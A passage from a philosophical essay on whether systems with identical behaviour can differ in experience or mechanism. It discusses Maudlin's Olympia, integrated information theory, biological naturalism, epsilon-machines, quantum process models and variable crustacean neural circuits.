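Even if Chalmers's arguments succeed, they don't show that systems with the same outputs have the same experiences. Suppose the surgeons replaced larger and larger regions of the brain with lookup tables, until a single table controlled the body. The patient's behaviour would stay the same, but the internal organisation would change. The states that made up his judgements about his experience might disappear. Chalmers relies on the patient being rational but massively mistaken about his experience, and that step would fail if nobody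 were left to make those judgements. His arguments therefore support sameness of experience only when the replacement preserves the organisation part by part.

### Olympia and the idle machinery

Chalmers assumes that, until someone flips the switch, the backup circuit plays no part in his processing and has no effect on his experience. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) uses a similar assumption to argue against the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

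A machine runs a program only if it does the right thing with the data it has and would have done the right thing with other data. Computational theorists use the second requirement to answer Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin's argument does not need Putnam's claim, and that Maudlin assumes the second requirement blocks it. Maudlin argues that the requirement causes problems of its own.

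Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which stores data in water troughs. A full trough can stand for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose Klara runs a program that, given certain data, produces a toothache. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them and uses pipes to link troughs that represent the same location. A simple arm can now move along the row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara would have done. The arm's actions don't depend on what the troughs contain, so on its own it isn't computing anything interesting.

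Maudlin then adds a float at each trough and a row of copies of Klara. A wooden block between the gears of each copy holds it in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. If the arm comes to a trough with an unexpected water level, the float there moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block from the corresponding copy. That copy takes over and the arm stops. He calls the assembly Olympia. Since it would respond correctly to any data, it is running Klara's program. With the toothache data, however, no float moves and all the copies stay still.

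If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. If someone disconnects the copies, only the arm can still operate, and a computational theorist has to say that the toothache is gone. Yet the physical activity is exactly the same in both cases. Maudlin holds that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period. He concludes that this principle is incompatible with the computational theory.

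The change can be much smaller than disconnecting the copies. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if it started. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. At some point the toothache would have to stop, although the machine was still running as before. Maudlin also imagines recording a brain twice, with the same neurons firing in the same pattern each time, but cutting a connection between the recordings that played no part in either. A computational theorist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

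One could reply that experience depends partly on what a system is ready to do, even if it never does it. This reply is consistent, but it implies that whether a system has a toothache can depend on whether a chain that nobody pulls has rusted. The reply is more attractive for intelligence or understanding, which are more like capacities than experience is.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, instead changes the account of what it takes to run a program. In his view, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and a system can run a program for some inputs without being able to run it for all of them. This makes the extra copies unnecessary. The view needs some minimum requirement, or a mere replay would count as running the program for a single input. *The Many Computations Interpretation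 (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) suggests that a system has to check at every step whether it is still on course, which a replay does not do. Olympia's floats do make such a check, although each registers only whether one trough is full.

Another objection, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) attributes to Klein, is that Olympia has the results of a computation built into it, and so isn't doing the sort of computation that consciousness might depend on. Maudlin does have to know what Klara would do before he can arrange the troughs and floats, much as the programmers of Block's table had to work out its responses in advance.

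Kanai and Ma reply that spare machinery counts as part of a system's organisation only if it helps to produce the system's present state. In the recurrent device, the cell for *y* helps to produce the state at every step, and it is also the part that would respond if someone intervened. They mistakenly describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, when the arm carries out nearly all the activity and the copies of Klara are idle. Applied to the copies, their reply implies that Olympia does not have Klara's organisation, so their theory doesn't require Olympia to have a toothache.

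But idle parts are hard to exclude altogether. Suppose an engineer builds the "exclusive or" in the toy system from two paths. When *u* is 0, *x* goes straight through, and when *u* is 1, an inverter flips it. If every input in a run is 0, the inverter does nothing, and removing it would leave the run unchanged. Yet without it the device would no longer follow the equations. Kanai and Ma could treat the two paths as a single component that is active on every run, but they would then have to explain why the arm and the copies of Klara don't also form a single component.

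Maudlin's conclusion conflicts with this view less than it may seem to. He thinks a brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, might be conscious if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. His complaint is that a program specifies too little about which parts carry out the computation. The problem is also less serious for Chalmers's principle taken alone, on which the same organisation brings the same experience, but a change in organisation need not change experience. The piece of metal could alter Olympia's organisation without changing its toothache, if it has one.

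### Who decides which interventions count?

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), a companion paper, addresses the concern that a theorist who chooses the admissible interventions and readouts also decides which systems are the same. It does so by separating labels from causes. Whether a voltage opens a particular gate is a fact about the circuit, whatever label an observer gives the voltage. Scientists have to choose which variables to study, but experiments can show that they chose badly if disturbing the system doesn't produce the effects they predicted.

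This is a good answer to the charge that any grouping of a system's states is acceptable, but it doesn't single out one grouping. One of Kanai and Ma's conditions is that a grouping must be closed, meaning that the current group and the next input together determine the next group. Several groupings of the four-position parity box meet this condition. Putting a with b and c with d tracks whether the number of 1s is even, and putting a with c and b with d does the same for the 0s. Putting a with d and b with c tracks whether the total number of presses is even. The box's physical transitions support all three groupings, as well as the full set of four positions, so the condition doesn't determine which of these is the box's organisation.

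Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and leave it open. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing one level of detail, but they don't adopt it or any other, and they allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level at once. They expect theories of consciousness to guide the search for the right level, and experiments to test the theories' predictions about what happens when someone disturbs a system. These experiments can show which parts affect memory, speech or attention. To decide which parts matter for experience, researchers also need a way to tell when experience is present, which is itself in dispute for an unfamiliar system.

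How much the view requires depends on the level chosen. If only the buttons and the display are admissible, it becomes canonical functionalism again. If every physical manipulation is admissible, down to single molecules, a silicon chip will not match a neuron, and perhaps only a physical duplicate will match a brain. Most functionalists want a level in between, such as Chalmers's level of individual neurons. Kanai and Ma accept that the comparison should also include metabolism or electromagnetic fields if these turn out to matter for consciousness. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious could therefore accept their whole definition and insist only that more features be compared.

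## The view that physical make-up matters

Integrated information theorists and biological naturalists both hold that a computer could match a person response for response and still not share the person's experience. Integrated information theorists think the computer would lack the right pattern of causes and effects among its physical parts, though silicon parts could have that pattern if they were arranged differently. Biological naturalists think it would lack life, or some process that goes on in living tissue.

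### From experience to physical units

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have been developing integrated information theory (IIT) for more than twenty years. They start from experience and work towards the brain, the reverse of the usual order. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they think every experience must have. An experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a unified whole, has definite borders and has an internal structure. For example, someone who wakes up facing a white wall sees the left and right sides of the scene together (unity), doesn't see the wall behind her head (borders) and sees her body as lying on the bed (structure).

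The theorists then turn each property into a requirement on physical things. They define physical existence as having causes and effects, so they require the physical basis of an experience to have causes and effects within itself. These must be specific and structured, and they must belong to a definite set of units that, as a whole, doesn't reduce to its parts. The theorists call this step an "inference to a good explanation", so it isn't a deduction. A functionalist could agree that experience is unified but explain the unity differently, for example by a person's ability to use everything she sees in a single line of thought.

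Applying the theory requires a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, that are each on or off. An experimenter would put the units into every possible combination of states and record which states follow and how often. The calculation uses only the resulting table, which leaves out what the units are made of.

### Counting coins

Two ordinary counting circuits show how the calculation works. Each has three units, A, B and C, and controls a tollbooth gate that opens at every eighth coin.

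| Coins so far | Binary counter (A, B, C) | Shift register (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |

In the binary counter, A flips at every coin, B flips if A was 1, and C flips if A and B were both 1. In the shift register, B takes A's old value, C takes B's old value, and A gets a new value that depends on all three old values. The eighth coin returns either circuit to 000 and opens the gate. The circuits respond identically to every sequence of coins, but changing a bit directly can distinguish them. If someone sets A to 1 after two coins, the binary counter needs five more coins to open the gate and the shift register needs four.

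IIT theorists would first ask whether the three units form a whole. They imagine cutting the influence of some units on others and look for the cut that makes the least difference, after correcting for the size of the cut. The system's integrated information, written $\varphi_s$, measures the difference this cut makes. In the binary counter, B and C never affect A, so cutting their influence on A changes nothing and $\varphi_s$ is 0. In the shift register, every cut severs an influence. A set of units with a higher $\varphi_s$ than any set that overlaps it is called a complex, and according to the theory only complexes have experiences.

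The theorists next work out the complex's structure by asking what the present state of each unit, and each combination of units, implies about the states just before and just after. If B is 1 in the shift register, then A was 1 before the last coin and C will be 1 after the next. The theorists call such a cause and effect a distinction if they don't reduce to those of smaller parts. Relations are the overlaps between the causes and effects of different distinctions. The integrated information of all the distinctions and relations adds up to Φ, which is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is. The pattern that the distinctions and relations form is supposed to be identical to the experience.

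A system can be a single whole and still have very little structure. Albantakis and colleagues find that a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour, forms one complex with a Φ of 7.65. Six units with more varied connections have a Φ of 6,747.

Albantakis and colleagues compare three coin-counting circuits, each with three units. All three go through eight states in the same order, stay in the same state when no coin arrives, and output 1 after eight inputs of 1. The comparison is made in state 100. One circuit is a complex with a $\varphi_s$ of 2 and a Φ of 21.01. Another has the same $\varphi_s$, but its Φ is only 3.64 because it has fewer distinctions and relations. The third has a $\varphi_s$ of 0, because unit A affects B and C but neither affects A, and it splits into two small complexes. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the three circuits do the same thing but differ from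 the inside.

A canonical functionalist has to treat the three circuits as equivalent, since they share a reduced machine with eight states. But a functionalist who cares about mechanism can tell them apart without IIT, as long as the individual units can be altered and read out. The example therefore counts against only canonical functionalism. It also doesn't show that the differences matter to experience, because Φ measures experience only if IIT is true, and nobody has independent knowledge of what it is like, if anything, to be a coin counter.

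Evidence for the theory has to come from people. The cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that patients who lose nearly all of it don't complain of any loss of consciousness. IIT theorists explain this by saying that the cerebellum is divided into modules that hardly interact. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, also cite a clinical index that the theory inspired. The index measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, and it distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well. This is good evidence that human consciousness goes with activity that is both varied and integrated. Functionalists can also accept this evidence, because the cerebellum does different work from the cortex and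 a sleeping brain does different work from a waking one. Researchers disagree about whether any experiment could support the stronger claim that experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

The theory makes one prediction that bears on Maudlin's argument about idle machinery. In a five-unit network described by Albantakis and colleagues, turning one unit off raises Φ somewhat from 10.79. If the unit is stuck off, Φ falls to 3.31, although all five units are in the same states as when it was merely off. By the same reasoning, disabling a silent neuron should change a person's experience even if no neuron's activity changes. IIT theorists therefore have to reject Maudlin's assumption that experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time.

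### A computer that simulates four units

Tononi and Koch held that digital computers would "experience next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of their position, their reason was that each transistor responds to only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, whatever program is running. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues replaced this general argument with a worked example.

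Marshall and colleagues designed a stored-program computer of 117 on-off units to simulate a system of four. One group of registers holds the simulated state, and another holds the rules that the four units follow. A selector combines the two to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers update. The computer reproduces the four-unit system's states in the same order, but it needs eight of its own updates for each simulated step.

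The four-unit target is a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. A different four-unit target, which follows a simple updating rule called Rule 110, has a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's structures remain simple and much the same when it simulates this target. Changing the program changes what the computer does but has little effect on the structure that, according to IIT, determines its experience.

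The design can be extended to simulate much larger systems, and Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. Exact calculations quickly become infeasible for larger machines, so there the conclusion relies on the architectural argument that everything in such a computer has to pass through a few bottlenecks, however large it gets. Marshall and colleagues apply this argument only to conventional computers and leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which have a more brain-like layout, could be conscious.

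Marshall and colleagues report that the computer fails to match its target at larger scales too. Their finding addresses the objection that Findlay and colleagues looked at the wrong level, since looking for a mind among individual transistors is like looking for a spreadsheet there. IIT theorists allow larger units, each made up of many components, and choose the level with the highest $\varphi_s$. But a larger unit must have integrated causal power of its own, and the groups of components that have it don't line up with the simulated units.

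Kanai and Ma think the choice of hardware elements as the starting point is itself imposed from outside. A system's natural units might instead be combinations of hardware variables, such as weighted sums, though Kanai and Ma leave open which combinations are right. They also don't assume the exclusion postulate, IIT's rule that a system has experience at only one level. Without that rule, a simulation might be conscious at its own level, whatever is true of the transistors.

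The case for exclusion seems weak to me as an argument from introspection.

Tononi and Koch say that a person's experience isn't accompanied by other, overlapping experiences with more or less content. But if part of someone's brain had an experience of its own, she could hardly expect to notice, since it wouldn't be her experience. So introspection may show that each experience has borders without ruling out that two experiences overlap. Without exclusion, the low Φ of the hardware would no longer settle whether the simulation is conscious, although defenders of the simulation would still have to show that the simulated units have causal powers of their own.

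### The case from living things

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he allows that life need not be carbon-based and doesn't claim to have shown that a conscious artefact is impossible.

Part of his case is that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Programmers can ignore the circuits because engineers designed computers to allow this, but brains evolved without any such design. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons fire both carry signals and help protect the cells from harmful by-products of their own metabolism.

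A functionalist can reply that a silicon part only has to reproduce the effects that a neuron's housekeeping has on other neurons. Seth answers that imagining a perfect silicon copy teaches us little about the actual world if there is good reason to think that such a copy is physically impossible. His examples make one look very difficult to build, but they do not show that it is impossible.

Seth also argues from energy use. Ordinary software can outlive any particular machine, but only because computers constantly correct errors to keep their 1s and 0s distinct, which takes a lot of energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, Seth suggests, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. This is a reason to doubt that brains run portable software, but it doesn't settle whether a less efficient machine could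 have the same experiences.

Seth bases his positive case on the idea that the brain continually predicts its sensory signals, and that what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. When the signals come from inside the body, the predictions serve mainly to keep the body in a safe condition. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, which prevents us from fainting. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents us with objects in space.

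Single cells also have to keep themselves alive. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars and not itself, a cell keeps rebuilding its own components and the boundary around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. To keep going, a cell has to take in energy and avoid settling into equilibrium with its surroundings. Seth draws on a mathematical framework, the free energy principle, in which this too can count as reducing prediction error. He therefore sees a continuity between a cell's survival and a person's perception, and suggests that the most basic experience may be a formless feeling of being alive.

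This is a plausible account of why so much human experience concerns the body, but it doesn't show that seeing red requires a metabolism. A robot could predict and regulate its own temperature and battery charge. Seth could point out that the robot doesn't rebuild its own material, but he would then need to explain why a system must do that to have any experience.

Seth compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet, but he accepts that computers really do play a version of chess. His comparison also leaves open whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because that depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or more like chess.

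### Roles and realisers

In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes the computational role of a state from its realiser, the biological mechanism that fills that role. In the simple theory of pain, humans and the silicon-based Martian have states with the same role but different realisers, and functionalists count both as being in pain. Block argues that this overlooks the possibility that experience requires a particular kind of biological realiser. The Martian might then have a state that does everything pain does, but feel nothing.

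People have both the roles and the realisers, so ordinary human cases don't show which matters. Block points out that, beyond humans, emphasising roles favours machines that carry out sophisticated computations, while emphasising realisers favours simple animals, whose nervous systems compute much less but work by biological mechanisms like ours.

Putnam compared pain to polio, a disease that doctors could tell apart from its symptoms only because they had found the virus. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a biological realiser needs a similar discovery. They would have to find a mechanism whose removal ends experience even when the computation continues. Such a mechanism would be hard to identify, since a subject whose computations were unchanged would presumably go on giving the same reports.

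### What is missing, and why does it matter?

Kanai and Ma ask anyone who denies that a brain simulation is conscious to name the structure it lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. IIT theorists give the most exact answer. They say the simulation lacks a complex with the right cause-effect structure, and that consciousness requires this structure because it accounts for the unity, borders and other essential properties of experience. Their argument is weak where it infers the physical requirements from those properties.

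Seth suggests several physical properties that might matter, including metabolism, self-production, electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing. His explanation of why they matter is strongest for emotion and bodily feeling. Block's distinction allows for an explanation but doesn't provide one. Some IIT theorists similarly ask biological naturalists to justify their position. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, calls it unscientific to add a requirement of biological material merely to avoid concluding that some very simple system is conscious.

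The demand is reasonable, but functionalists can apply it in a way that no answer could satisfy. Any explanation of why metabolism matters is likely to mention something that metabolism does, and a functionalist can always treat that as another role. For example, if a naturalist says that metabolism matters because it keeps a cell in existence, a functionalist can reply that anything else that did so would serve equally well. Functionalists also need to explain why carrying out a computation should feel like anything, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their framework doesn't do this.

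### Does the material matter in itself?

"Substrate matters" can mean that material makes a difference in itself, so that two systems with the same causal organisation at every level could differ in experience just because one is made of carbon and the other of silicon. It can also mean that only organisation matters, but few materials can support it, just as a knife only has to cut but can't be made from something as soft as butter.

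IIT theorists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The theorists' objection to calling conventional computers conscious concerns how the parts are connected.

Most of Seth's arguments also concern what silicon can support, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Seth, sorts theories of consciousness by the level of organisation that each treats as critical, from behaviour up to an organism in its environment. It treats dependence on a material as a limit on what can realise these kinds of organisation. But it starts from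 the premise that experience depends on organisation, which someone who thinks material matters in itself would deny.

Block's proposal could mean either of two things. A biological realiser might matter because of how its ions and molecules interact. In that case, a sufficiently detailed description of its organisation would include those interactions, and another material that behaved in the same way would suffice. Or the material might matter in itself, so that no other material would suffice, however exactly it copied those interactions. The arguments from nitric oxide, metabolism and cause-effect structure give little support to this second, stronger claim.

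The coin counters and the 117-unit computer are supposed to be actual cases in which systems do the same thing but differ in experience, whereas Seth's arguments about neurons mostly suggest that silicon could not match a brain's function. To show that even a perfect functional match could lack experience, a biological naturalist has to argue that experience depends on living processes themselves, not just on the responses they produce.

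## Whether a distribution over futures determines the mechanism behind it

Two probabilistic devices can give the same probability to every possible future, have no redundant states to merge, and still work differently. The two parity boxes differ only in their redundant states, and Kanai and Ma proved something close to this for deterministic machines with the same future behaviour.

### Two states or infinitely many

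A device with two internal states, A and B, emits one symbol at each step. In A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and moves to A, with equal probability. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. This device is a special case of the "Simple Nonunifilar Source", which *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) describes with adjustable probabilities.

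A 0 always leaves the device in A, so an observer who has just seen a 0 knows the device's state. Suppose that *n* ones follow. The device may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at the first 1, the second, or any other up to the *n*th. It can't have gone to B and come back, because coming back would have produced a 0. That leaves *n* + 1 possible paths. Each path consists of *n* steps of probability 1/2, so they are all equally likely, and all but one of them end in B. Therefore

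$$P(\text{B} \mid 0 \text{ and then } n \text{ ones}) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The device emits a 0 half the time when it is in B and never when it is in A, so

$$P(\text{next is } 0 \mid 0 \text{ and then } n \text{ ones}) = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of being in B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
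| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

As the run of ones gets longer, the probability of a 0 approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

A second device is a counter that stores the number of 1s since the last 0. When the count is *n*, it emits a 0 with probability *n*/(2(*n* + 1)) and resets to zero. Otherwise it emits a 1 and adds one to the count. After any history that contains a 0, the counter and the two-state device give the same probabilities for the next symbol and, by multiplying these probabilities, for every longer sequence. But the counter needs infinitely many states, because every count leads to a different prediction. Its states are the causal states of the process, which makes the counter the epsilon-machine.

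The two-state device spends half its time in each state, so its state amounts to 1 bit of memory. For the causal states, Barnett and Crutchfield give a figure of about 2.71 bits. (The figure is finite because high counts are rare.)

Suppose someone opens the two-state device and sets it to B by hand. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 for as long as the ones continue. No state of the counter gives this prediction. The device is often in B during normal operation, but an observer can never be certain of this from the symbols alone, so the prediction after *n* ones is a mixture of the predictions from A and B.

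So the device's state contains information about the future that isn't in the past symbols. Someone who could see the state before each step would face an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits about the next symbol, since the next symbol is certain in A and a fair coin toss in B. Someone who knew only the past symbols, however many, would face about 0.68 bits. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) calls this kind of extra information in a model's states "oracular information". The counter has none, because its count is a function of the past symbols.

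The example is a problem for anyone who wants to extend canonical functionalism to systems that involve chance. The device in state A and the counter at zero have the same complete profile. In deterministic machines, states with the same profile still match after any shared sequence of inputs. Here the match ends after both systems emit a single 1, because the device is then in either A or B, while the counter is at one, where its profile is an even mixture of the profiles of A and B. A functionalist could count only the profile given the history, but that would ignore a physical difference between A and B that affects what happens next. If they instead count the profile of the actual internal state, a match at the start does not guarantee a match later.

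The problem remains when the mechanism takes inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel whose output depends on its input, but whose internal states change in the same way as those of the two-state source. It too can run on two states but has infinitely many causal states. Because the input doesn't affect how the internal states change, trying every possible input sequence would not reveal which version is producing the output.

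Nobody could build a counter with no upper limit. A counter that stopped at 20 would make slightly wrong predictions after any longer run of ones, but only about one run in 95,000 is longer, and the error would be less than 0.024. A real counter would therefore match the two-state device only approximately, though a tester might need a very long record to notice the difference. According to *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013), any model of the source in which the current state and next symbol determine the next state needs infinitely many states, so the problem isn't specific to the counter.

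### What is unique about the epsilon-machine

None of this contradicts the theorem that a process has only one epsilon-machine, because the theorem applies only to machines that meet two conditions. First, the machine must be unifilar, meaning that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Second, any two states must give different probabilities to at least one future sequence. The two-state source meets the second condition but not the first, because after emitting a 1 in A it may be in either state.

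Travers and Crutchfield prove uniqueness for machines with finitely many states. If a machine meets both conditions and every state can eventually lead to every other, an observer's uncertainty about its current state almost always shrinks exponentially as they watch its output, even when no finite sequence identifies the state with certainty. For example, a machine might alternate between tossing two coins with different biases. No finite record of heads and tails shows for certain which coin is next, but over time the frequencies at odd and even steps make it overwhelmingly clear. Each state therefore corresponds to a class of infinite pasts, and different states correspond to different classes because they give different distributions over futures. This makes the machine a relabelled copy of the one built from the causal states, so any two such machines for the same process are relabelled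 copies of each other.

Dropping the second condition lets in machines with redundant states, such as a four-state loop that does the work of two. These are no more troubling than the four-position parity box. Dropping the first lets in machines like the two-state source, and here the differences go deeper. Travers and Crutchfield point out that any process that some hidden Markov model can generate has infinitely many models of this kind that aren't relabelled copies of one another. (A hidden Markov model is a machine with unseen states that change, and emit symbols, with fixed probabilities.)

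Within the class where uniqueness holds, a finite amount of information can be enough to identify the machine. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ϵ-machines from finite summaries*, considers finite epsilon-machines for which some finite sequence of outputs reveals the current state. For two such machines, let *a* and *b* be the sequence lengths needed to pin down even the hardest state of each machine. Let *d* be the greatest length needed to tell any two states of the same machine apart by their futures. If both machines give the same probability to every sequence of length

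$$a + b + d + 1,$$

they are the same machine up to relabelling. For the Even Process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length, a 0 reveals one state and the sequence 0, 1 reveals the other, while one further symbol is enough to tell their futures apart. So the exact probabilities of all six-symbol sequences distinguish its epsilon-machine from any other in this class that needs no longer sequences than it does. As with tests on deterministic machines, this requires a prior limit on how complicated the inside of the box may be, and it also requires exact probabilities.

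In *The Past and the Future in the Present*, Crutchfield and Ellison (2010) distinguish predicting a system from modelling it. They write that modelling tries to express the mechanisms behind the observations, and they compare it to decrypting a system's hidden organisation. They then present the epsilon-machine as the way to do this. But the epsilon-machine for the two-state source is an endless counter, although no part of the source counts. It describes exactly what an observer must remember to predict the source, not how the source works. The epsilon-machine is still a sensible standard to compare other models with. Crutchfield and colleagues call it "arguably the best" description of a process, but also list it as one of many, some larger and some smaller.

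### Would the simplest mechanism be unique?

When many mechanisms fit the predictions, choosing the simplest doesn't always single one out. It seems to work for the two-state source, since two states are simpler than infinitely many.

*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) studies processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last one. One example is a coin in a box that turns over with a fixed probability each time the box is shaken, where the symbols are the faces it shows. Unless that probability is exactly 1/2, the epsilon-machine has two states, one for each face, and needs 1 bit of memory. It needs the full bit even when the probability is 0.45 and the last face barely helps predict the next.

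A machine that only has to generate the sequence can use less memory. An earlier three-state design puts most of the coin's nearly random behaviour into one state, which it occupies 90 per cent of the time when the probability is 0.45. It then needs only about 0.57 bits, despite having an extra state, so which machine is simpler depends on whether we count states or measure memory in bits. Ruebeck and colleagues show that the best two-state generator needs even less memory, about 0.44 bits.

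When the coin turns over with probability 3/4, they find two generators that tie for the least memory. One has a state S that always emits a 0, and a state T that emits a 1 with probability 3/4 and a 0 with probability 1/4. After emitting a 0 it goes to T. After emitting a 1 it goes to S with probability 2/3 and to T with probability 1/3. So the probability of a 1 is 3/4 after a 0, and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 after a 1, which matches the coin. The other generator is the same with the 0s and 1s swapped. Both need about 0.92 bits of memory. Renaming the states can't turn one generator into the other, because only the first has a state that always emits a 0.

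An observer who knew every probability of this process, and also knew that its generator used the least possible memory, still couldn't tell which generator produced it. A further preference might select one, but nothing in the process would support that preference. There is also no general method for finding the smallest generator. In 2011, *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* reported that the search for a standard model among machines that aren't unifilar had "evaded solution". Ruebeck and colleagues later solved the problem, but only for this simple family.

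### Quantum models of ordinary processes

The models so far are all classical, meaning their memory is always in one of several fully distinct states. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (Gu, Wiesner and colleagues, 2011) shows that a quantum system can often generate the same process with less memory than the epsilon-machine needs.

Any model has to store at least as much information as the past and future of the process share, and the epsilon-machine often stores more. In the coin example, it stores which face is up, which takes 1 bit. But if the next shake turns the coin over with probability 0.4, the current face has little effect on what follows, and the past and future share only about 0.03 bits. Gu and colleagues found that this waste occurs whenever two causal states can both emit the same symbol and move to the same next state, because the information that distinguished them is then lost.

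A quantum memory doesn't have to keep the two causal states fully distinct. If *p* is the probability that the coin turns over, the model stores the two faces as

$$|S_0\rangle = \sqrt{1-p}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{p}\,|1\rangle, \qquad |S_1\rangle = \sqrt{p}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{1-p}\,|1\rangle.$$

Measuring the memory produces each symbol with probability equal to the square of its coefficient, so the output has the right statistics. The symbol also determines which of the two states comes next. As *p* approaches 1/2, the states become more alike, and no measurement can reliably tell them apart. Their overlap reduces the amount of memory needed, measured as the entropy of the average stored state. At *p* = 0.4, this entropy is about 0.08 bits, compared with the classical figure of 1 bit and the minimum of 0.03.

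Gu and colleagues prove that a quantum model can use less memory than the epsilon-machine whenever the epsilon-machine stores more information than the past and future share. This doesn't contradict Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof of minimality, because the quantum model doesn't keep the classes of histories fully separate. The theorem also doesn't imply that the quantum model predicts any better.

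Physicists have built small quantum models of stochastic processes with photons. For one process, *Experimental quantum processing enhancement in modelling stochastic processes* (2016) reports a measured memory entropy of 0.19 bits for the quantum model and 0.818 bits for the classical one. The experimenters destroyed the photon's state each time they read it and used non-quantum logic to prepare the next one, so the whole apparatus used more than 0.19 bits of memory. Gu and colleagues describe a more elaborate procedure that would keep the memory small throughout.

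A saving in entropy is an average, so a single simulator of the coin would still need a two-dimensional quantum system. *Single-shot quantum memory advantage in the simulation of stochastic processes* (2018) describes an experiment that achieved a stricter saving, in the number of dimensions. Any classical simulator of the process needs three distinguishable memory states, but the experiment encoded the three corresponding quantum states in a two-dimensional system. This is possible when one of the three states is a combination of the other two, as in an example that *Quantum generation of stochastic processes* (2024) works out.

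The smallest possible quantum model is usually unknown. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) describes systematic ways to improve on classical models, including for systems with inputs, but calls it "highly nontrivial" to prove that a given quantum model is the best one.

The probabilities of future symbols set a minimum on how much memory a mechanism needs, but they don't determine how much it has or whether that memory is classical or quantum. Examining the mechanism's internal states would reveal the difference, because measuring overlapping quantum states generally disturbs them, whereas reading the face of an ordinary coin leaves it unchanged.

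### Similar rhythms from different nervous systems

Biologists have found a similar but looser match in a real circuit. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives muscles in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, modelled this circuit as three cells connected by seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each cell, with different mixtures of ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

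About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared these with recordings from lobsters on 15 features, including the length of the cycle and the timing of each cell's burst. On every feature, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, fell within the animals' range. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their synapses and ion channels were very different.

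The simulations show that a nervous system could vary in this way, and measurements suggest that real ones do. *Variable Channel Expression in Identified Single and Electrically Coupled Neurons* (Schulz, Goaillard and Marder, 2006) reports that the amounts of some ion channels in the same identified neurons varied two- to fourfold between crabs.

These circuits are not strictly predictively equivalent, because two circuits within the normal range on 15 features can still have small differences in timing that a long enough recording would reveal. Prinz and colleagues compared the rhythms the model circuits produce when undisturbed, so the closest exact notion is passive equivalence.

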